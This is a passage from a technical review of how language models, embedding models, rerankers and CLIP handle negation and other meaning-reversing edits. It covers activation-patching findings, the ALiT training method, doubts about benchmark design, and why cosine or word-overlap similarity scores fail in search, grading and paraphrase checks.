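The evidence for the first two steps comes from activation patching. The researchers run the model on both versions of a question, copy one piece of its internal state from one run into the other, and measure how far this shifts the model's preference between the two answers. A shift of 100% would restore the preference from the other run. Swapping what the category words receive from "not" shifted it by up to 15%. Swapping what the last position receives from the category words shifted it by up to 22%, but swapping what it receives directly from "not" shifted it by only 1%.

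For the later steps, the researchers picked the five heads whose attention changed most and 256 of about 353,000 neurons. They then reset these heads and neurons to their values for the question without "not".

| What they reset | Shift back towards the original answer | Same number of random components |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 21% | 2% |
| 256 neurons | 25% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35% | 2% |

The chosen components clearly matter, but they account for only about a third of the effect. The neurons also do more than promote an alternative answer. When the researchers doubled the changes that "not" causes in these neurons, the original answer became much less likely and the alternative slightly less likely.

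### Removing the signal

The information that reaches the last position might already specify the new answer, or it might be a general signal that the original answer no longer applies. To find out which, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the model's internal state for each original question from its state for the negated version. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Their average similarity to their mean was 0.85, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal.

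They then gave Gemma 3 12B negated questions and subtracted the signal at the last position, without changing the prompt. At the most effective layer, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Given "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model could answer "Madrid", as if the "not" were absent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and its answer changed as predicted.

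The results for the other models are weaker. An appendix gives the share of original answers at one chosen layer in each model, before and after removal.

| Model | Original answer before removal | Original answer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |

(The "before" figures are above zero because rerunning the model did not always reproduce its earlier answer.)

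The chosen layer was a poor one for Llama. Removing the signal at an earlier layer, and throughout the model's answer, moved Llama's preference about a fifth of the way back on factual questions. Even then, it gave the original answer only 21% of the time. A single removable signal therefore explains what happens in the Gemma models fairly well, but explains much less of what happens in Qwen and Llama. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can run this test on GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5.

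### Why the original answer survives

When Gemma 3 12B gave a negated question the same answer as the original, the processes that operated in successful cases were also present, but weaker. Adding "not" reduced one head's attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded and from 38% to 17% when it failed. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the correction is often too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. Artificially strengthening it changed the answer in only 42% of the failures.

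They also checked whether the heads that retrieve the original answer support it more strongly in cases that later fail, as their explanation might suggest. None of the four models showed this, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was significantly weaker in those cases. The link between confidence and repetition therefore still has no demonstrated cause.

Zhou and colleagues gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared each model's scores for two possible answers. The models chose correctly 92% to 97% of the time without the negation and 45% to 58% of the time with it, which is about chance. But adding the negation moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. The researchers blame shortcuts in the later layers. When they disabled attention in those layers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures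 are somewhat optimistic because they come from the starting layer that worked best for each model.

The two explanations are compatible. A model repeats its answer when the support for it outweighs the correction, which can happen because the support is too strong or the correction is too weak.

Studies disagree more sharply about what the model does with the excluded answer. Zhou and colleagues found that models mostly build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "liquid" and "solid". Yoon and colleagues found that models give default answers that depend little on what is excluded. The prompts may explain the difference, since "not gas" leaves a few obvious alternatives while "not the capital of Spain" leaves nearly every city in the world.

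### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, training might strengthen it. The alternative objective that Yoon and colleagues devised, which corrects confident answers more strongly, is called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the score that a model gives to each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let z be the scores after the original question and z^neg the scores after the negated one. The training target exaggerates the difference between them by a factor β:

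$$\tilde{z}(\beta) = z + \beta\,(z^{\text{neg}} - z), \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

The method uses the smallest β, up to 20, at which some other word leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led before negation.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, a lead of 4. After negation, "Madrid" scores 8 and "Paris" 7, so the model still answers "Madrid". Adding "not" lowered the score for "Madrid" by 2 and raised the score for "Paris" by 1. Multiplying both changes by 8/3 gives "Madrid" about 4.7 and "Paris" about 8.7, which puts "Paris" ahead by 4. Training then moves the model towards these scores, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the original questions.

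The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA questions and compared ALiT with three existing methods. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model a specific alternative answer. Unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to prefer an alternative to the original answer.

| Training | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other datasets | New answer of the right kind, other datasets | Variety of answers, other datasets |
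|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 97% | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 97% | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| DPO | 100% | 99% | 53% | 84% |

(Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer in each category.)

ALiT was the only method that did well on every measure. It also barely changed the average score on four tests of general ability, which went from 78.0% before training to 77.7% after.

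The gain on other datasets is weaker evidence about reading than it may appear, because the researchers pooled the questions from all five datasets. About 70% of those questions are about images, and only about 10% come with a passage. The researchers don't give separate results for the questions with passages.

The 40% reported for ALiT on questions that rule out the model's favourite answer is also doubtful. The same breakdown gives 67% for all other questions, and the two groups could not combine to give an overall rate of 85% or 97% unless the breakdown uses a different averaging method that the paper doesn't describe.

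### Whether the questions are a fair test

Hardly anyone would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", since almost any word is a correct answer but of little use to the person asking. A model might reasonably take the "not" for a mistake and answer the more likely question, as with the altered puzzles. Other questions in the set are even stranger, such as "What is by no means the capital of India?" GPT-5.6 Luna checked the questions for grammar and clarity but was instructed to ignore whether they were natural.

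Negating an ordinary question often does not reverse its meaning. For example, "Isn't Madrid the capital of Spain?" invites the answer "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that negated yes/no questions can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses more neutral wording such as "Is it false that". Most of the questions in Yoon and colleagues' set begin with "what" or "who", so they avoid this ambiguity, but a reader still has to guess why someone would ask them.

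If models were treating "not" as a slip, a clear instruction to choose an incorrect option should help. Yoon and colleagues built a fifth version of each question that apparently gave such an instruction, but they left it out of the final set and report no results for it. The weaker internal response to "not" in failed cases doesn't settle the matter either, since a model that had inferred a slip might show the same response.

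No people answered the questions either. Three of the researchers checked samples of the questions and of the marking, and they agreed with GPT-5.6 Luna's marks 96% of the time. The marking is therefore probably sound, but there is no human score to compare with the models' 48% and 60%. The researchers' contrast with human thinking is based on earlier psychological studies, in which people seem to think of the original statement and use it to work out what to exclude.

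The paper also doesn't say whether the models could reason before answering. A model that first writes "Madrid is the capital, so I need another city" can easily avoid repeating itself. OpenAI sets GPT-5.6 models to a medium level of reasoning unless the user chooses otherwise, so GPT-5.6 Luna may have reasoned, but the researchers could have turned this off. Luna is also a small model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page describes it as designed for cost-sensitive work and roughly equivalent to the earlier "nano" models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The internal analysis traces how a model moves from the end of the question straight to its answer, so it may not apply to a model that reasons first.

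The paper says that the supporting text for the passage questions was the same in both versions, but it doesn't say how much of that text the models received or in what form. Searching through pages about a whole fictional family is a different task from reading only the relevant paragraph.

A better test of reading comprehension would use negated questions that people have a reason to ask and that have only one correct answer. If a match report describes shots by Naomi Daniel and Amanda Collins, and only Daniel scores, "Which of them scored?" and "Which of them did not score?" are both natural questions. The answer to the second is Collins, and if a model answers "Daniel", it is hard to blame the error on an odd question.

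## Why similarity scores miss a change of meaning

Many programs compare two texts by computing a similarity score and acting on it, without using a model to interpret what the texts mean. A search engine returns the passages closest to a query, a grading program accepts an answer close enough to a reference answer, and a filter approves a paraphrase that stays close to the original. Meaning-changing edits are a hard case for all of these programs because the edits leave the wording almost the same.

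### Counting shared words

The simplest scores count words. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. If A and B are the two sets of words,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"She scored a goal from 25 metres away" has eight distinct words. Inserting "almost" makes nine, wherever it goes.

| Sentences compared | Overlap | Do they agree on whether she scored? |
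|---|---|---|
| Original and "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away" | 8/9 = 0.89 | No |
| Original and "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away" | 8/9 = 0.89 | Yes |
| The two edited sentences | 9/9 = 1.00 | No |
| Original and "Her goal came from 25 metres out" | 4/11 = 0.36 | Yes |

If a program treats two sentences as equivalent when their score reaches some threshold, no threshold can separate the two edits of the original, because both score 0.89. With a threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase in the last row, the program would also accept the cancelled goal. The only two sentences in the table with a perfect score have different meanings.

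Accounting for word order doesn't help here. If the program counts pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words, each edited sentence shares six of nine distinct pairs with the original, so both score 0.67. F1, the usual partial-credit score in reading comprehension, has a similar weakness. A model that answers "26 metres" when the correct answer is "23 metres" gets an F1 of 50%, because one of its two words is right.

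### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model learns to give related texts similar lists of numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v, each with D numbers, is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{D} u_k v_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Unlike a set of words, an embedding can reflect word order and negation, but it often does so only weakly.

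*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example of two headlines, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated their similarity at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine embedding models scored the first headline as more similar to its negation than to the second, and the ninth gave both pairs the same score.

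Cao then tested eight general-purpose models on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. When people considered the two sentences nearly unrelated, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence 99% of the time. They did so about half the time for pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, and about 23% of the time even for pairs rated above 0.8.

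Length can make this worse, since one word is a small part of a long text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports two similarity scores for a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars: 0.96 after the harmless addition of "very well" to "may be available", and 0.98 after a negation.

These comparisons are not entirely fair, because people usually negate a sentence by adding a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of its words. A test with natural examples therefore mixes differences in meaning with differences in wording. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured the effect of word overlap. When the reversals shared most of their words with the original and the paraphrases shared few, the reversal moved the embedding less than the paraphrase in all 180 comparisons. With word overlap held constant, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36. The two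 best of nine model configurations could then tell reversals from paraphrases fairly well, with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. (AUC is the chance that a random pair with the same meaning scores higher than a random pair with different meanings, so guessing gives 0.5.) Each of these figures rests on only ten pairs of each kind.

So reversals of meaning do affect embeddings, but wording affects them more. The unfair comparison is the realistic one for a program that has to judge ordinary edits.

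### Sentences with the same words

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, so wording gives a model little help in deciding which pairs have the same meaning. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" mean different things but contain the same words, so their Jaccard overlap is 1. Models trained on the paraphrase datasets of the time classified less than 40% of the pairs correctly. Adding PAWS examples to their training raised this to 85%.

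In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested newer models on PAWS, using pairs chosen so that word overlap did not predict the answer. Nineteen embedding models did little better than guessing. Most had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70.

Deng also gave both sentences to a language model together and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state. With Qwen, Llama and Mistral models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.90 to 0.96. It fell to about 0.5 when a random sentence replaced the second one. The same type of classifier also scored near 0.5 when given separate representations of the two sentences. The models could therefore detect whether two sentences matched when they processed them together, but a simple comparison of separate representations could not.

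The separate representations may still have contained the information. A more complex network, trained to compare them word by word, reached 0.68 to 0.87. It was trained on 49,000 pairs, about forty times as many as the simple classifier, and still did worse.

### Search queries that differ by a negation

Search is the most common use of embeddings, and the main test of negation in search reuses the edited passages from CondaQA. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of passages. For each passage, crowd workers wrote a query that it answers and the other passage in the pair does not. In one passage, cheaper alloys replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", while in its pair they replaced it throughout both countries. For these two passages, the workers asked which countries did not replace nickel and which did.

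The score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs for which a system ranks the correct passage first for both queries. Random ranking would succeed on 25% of pairs, and a system that ignores the negation would succeed on none. Three people each ranked ten sampled pairs without a mistake. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and added newer systems.

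| How the system compares query and passage | Best in 2023 | Best in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate embeddings | 11% | 39% (GritLM-7B) |
| A model reads the query with one passage at a time | 51% (MonoT5 3B) | 65% (Jina reranker) |
| A language model reads the query with both passages | Not tested | 77% (o3-mini) |

GritLM was the only embedding model to score above 25%. OpenAI's larger embedding model scored 23%. These results are from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably beat o3-mini if they read both passages.

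A simple condition explains how a model can respond to a negation and still score below chance. Let m₁ be the lead of passage 1 over passage 2 for query 1, and m₂ its lead for query 2. The first should be positive and the second negative. Define

$$p = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}$$

Here p is the model's preference for passage 1 regardless of the query, and r is its response to the change of query. Both rankings are right only if r is greater than the absolute value of p. Suppose passage 1 scores 0.820 and passage 2 scores 0.800 for query 1, and they score 0.810 and 0.805 for query 2. Passage 1's lead shrinks from 0.020 to 0.005, which is a change in the right direction. But r, half the change in the lead, is 0.0075, and p, the average lead, is 0.0125, so passage 1 still ranks first for query 2, where passage 2 should.

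*When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested models on reversed relations, such as "A causes B" and "B causes A". Each item has two passages and four instructions, two for each direction. Seven models that encode queries and passages separately got all four instructions right in 1.5% of items on average, compared with about 6% for guessing, and in 8% of more naturally written items. When the instructions differed in something visible, such as the intended audience, the same models ranked both directions correctly more than 94% of the time. Wu and Zhang found that the models often responded to the direction, but too weakly to overcome a fixed preference for one passage.

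### Negation that the score loses

Image search has the same problem. Models such as CLIP embed pictures and captions in the same space, so a program can find pictures for a description by cosine similarity. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that CLIP detects objects in pictures well but ranks pictures almost identically for "a person" and "no person". For queries with "no", a picture without the object outscored a picture with it only 11% of the time. None of the CLIP versions fine-tuned to handle negation or word order exceeded 19%.

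To find out where the negation was lost, researchers split each caption's embedding into the part explained by the object's name alone and the remainder. Ranking pictures by the remainder alone put the right picture first 68% of the time. The embedding therefore contained the negation, and the negation favoured the right pictures, but the object's name outweighed it in the final score. For "neither A nor B", however, the remainder favoured the right pictures only 17% of the time, so giving it more weight would not have helped.

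They then scored each object separately and used a program to apply the logic. If p is the estimated probability that a person is present, the score for "no person" is 1 − p. This raised the 11% to 89%. A fuller version of the method improved accuracy on their test of logical expressions from 58% to 86%, left ordinary image search almost unchanged and added about 4% to search time. They tested it mostly on queries about one or two objects, and the method can't help if the model fails to detect an object.

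Audio search has a similar weakness. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), text embeddings placed a negated query at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase, and the search still favoured recordings with the unwanted sound.

The explanation carries over to text in part. Wu and Zhang's weak response to direction fits it, and so does a repair described in *NSFL* (2026), which exaggerates the difference between a negated query q₂ and its plain version q₁:

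$$S'(q_2, d) = 2S(q_2, d) - S(q_1, d)$$

In the invented example above, this lowers passage 1's score for query 2 from 0.810 to 0.800 and raises passage 2's from 0.805 to 0.810, which puts passage 2 first. In general, the second ranking is now right whenever p is less than 3r, whereas before p had to be less than r. The method raised paired accuracy on NevIR by 19% to 25%, which would have been impossible if the embeddings had ignored the negation. But it needs both versions of the query, and an ordinary user types only one.

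Deng's results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. A classifier given both embeddings should have been able to detect even a faint difference between the two flights, but it performed near chance. The evidence is therefore fairly good that text embeddings contain explicit negation that the similarity score fails to reflect, but it is mixed for exchanged roles.

Subtracting a detector's output from 1, the repair used for images, works less well for text. A passage that denies something usually still mentions it, whereas a picture with no person in it shows no trace of one. A detector for "Daniel scored" could easily respond to "Daniel almost scored", and the subtraction would not correct that mistake.

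### What goes wrong in use

A language model can read every word correctly and still give a wrong answer if the search system supplies the wrong passage. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed the NevIR passages in a collection of about 2,000 and searched it with a combination of embeddings and word matching. The right passage came first for only 34% of queries. The right passage and a near-copy that contradicts it were both in the top ten for 93%, so a model that receives ten passages will usually have both.

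Contradictory copies also push out other useful results. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added rewritten documents with negated facts to six collections. The share of relevant points covered by the first 20 results fell by 5 to 27 percentage points, depending on the collection and search method. Any near-duplicates would cause some of this loss, since they take up places in the list.

Missing a negation can have serious consequences. Weller and colleagues show a Google result about seizures that listed holding the person down and putting something in their mouth as things to do. The source, a University of Utah page, had listed them as things not to do. The error came from how Google extracted the text, not from how it ranked the page.

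Grading answers by similarity has the same flaw. Frias tested an evaluator from LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building such systems. By default, the evaluator accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's examples, it accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. It accepted right answers only 3 to 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

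Frias also audited a working system's check on whether rewritten instructions had kept their meaning. The check flagged rewrites whose similarity scores fell below 0.60, and it missed all 56 meaning-changing edits, none of which scored below 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The check also passed all 15 harmless rewrites. A stricter threshold would barely have helped, because the harmless rewrites scored from 0.87 to 0.99 and many of the meaning-changing edits scored just as high.

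Similarity can still pick up large changes. Tran used a language model to judge whether the perturber tool's edits had kept the text's meaning, and found a moderate correlation (0.57) between its judgments and cosine similarity. Because cosine similarity partly overlapped with the judge and would have added little, Tran paired the judge with edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. A score that correlates with meaning across many kinds of edit can still miss a change of meaning caused by a single word.

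### Repairs and their costs

The easiest repair leaves the embedding model alone and gives more weight to the numbers in each embedding that change when a sentence is negated. Cao learned these weights from sentences that were each paired with a paraphrase and a negation. On a harder test that combines negations with opposites, training on 200 examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%, compared with 33% for guessing. On simple negations, accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. A program can avoid that loss by using the weights only for tasks where negation matters.

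Retraining the embedding model has a larger effect but does more damage to its other abilities. Deng fine-tuned three models on PAWS and raised their AUC to between 0.87 and 0.93, but the correlation between their scores and human similarity ratings fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6, and they became worse at recognising duplicate questions. Van den Elsen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained on NevIR. They could reduce the damage to ordinary search by choosing when to stop training, with little or no loss on NevIR. But for most types of model, training on NevIR did not improve results on another set of queries about exclusions.

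Adapters are small sets of extra weights that researchers train while the original model stays fixed, so training takes little compute and the change is easy to remove. Tan and Blanco used them to train Llama models on negation and report better results on all five of their negation benchmarks, including NevIR. But the Llama models read each NevIR query together with both passages, so the results don't show whether an adapter would help a model that embeds the query and passages separately.

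Reading both texts together works better but takes much more computing. A search engine can embed a million passages once and reuse the results for every query, whereas a model that reads the query with each passage would have to run a million times per query. The usual compromise is to find a few candidates with embeddings, then reorder them with the slower model, called a reranker.

Bian and colleagues reranked the top 20 results. Paired accuracy rose from 11% to 43% with a small reranker and to 59% with Qwen3 14B, which reasoned before grading each passage. On one graphics card, the small reranker took about six minutes to process some 55,000 query–passage pairs. Qwen took about six and a half hours for a similar number, though the two timings are not strictly comparable. In 27% of cases, Qwen gave both passages the same grade, usually the highest, which is for passages that explicitly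 satisfy the query, even though at most one of them did.

A reranker reads the two texts together, but it can still be good at detecting one kind of edit and poor at another. The Jina reranker that led its category on NevIR with 65% appears to be the one that scored only 0.64 on Deng's PAWS pairs, close to the embedding models. BGE-reranker-large scored 0.94 on PAWS but 43% on NevIR. It is therefore worth testing a reranker on the kind of edit that matters for its intended use before choosing it.

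An entailment check uses a model to judge whether one text follows from another. This is closer to what a paraphrase filter needs to test, but the measured results are disappointing. Frias's entailment model had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of edited instructions but 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set had only 40 items, so the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71. On NevIR, two rankers trained on entailment data ranked 30% and 34% of pairs correctly. These were small, older models, and a current language model would probably do better.

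Strict entailment is also the wrong standard for some edits. "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away" does not entail that she scored from exactly 25 metres, so a careful checker should reject the two as paraphrases, even though both give the same answer to "Did she score?" To test whether an edit matters to a particular question, a program can ask a model that question with each version of the text and compare the answers. This takes two runs of the model and works only if the model is sensitive to words such as "almost".
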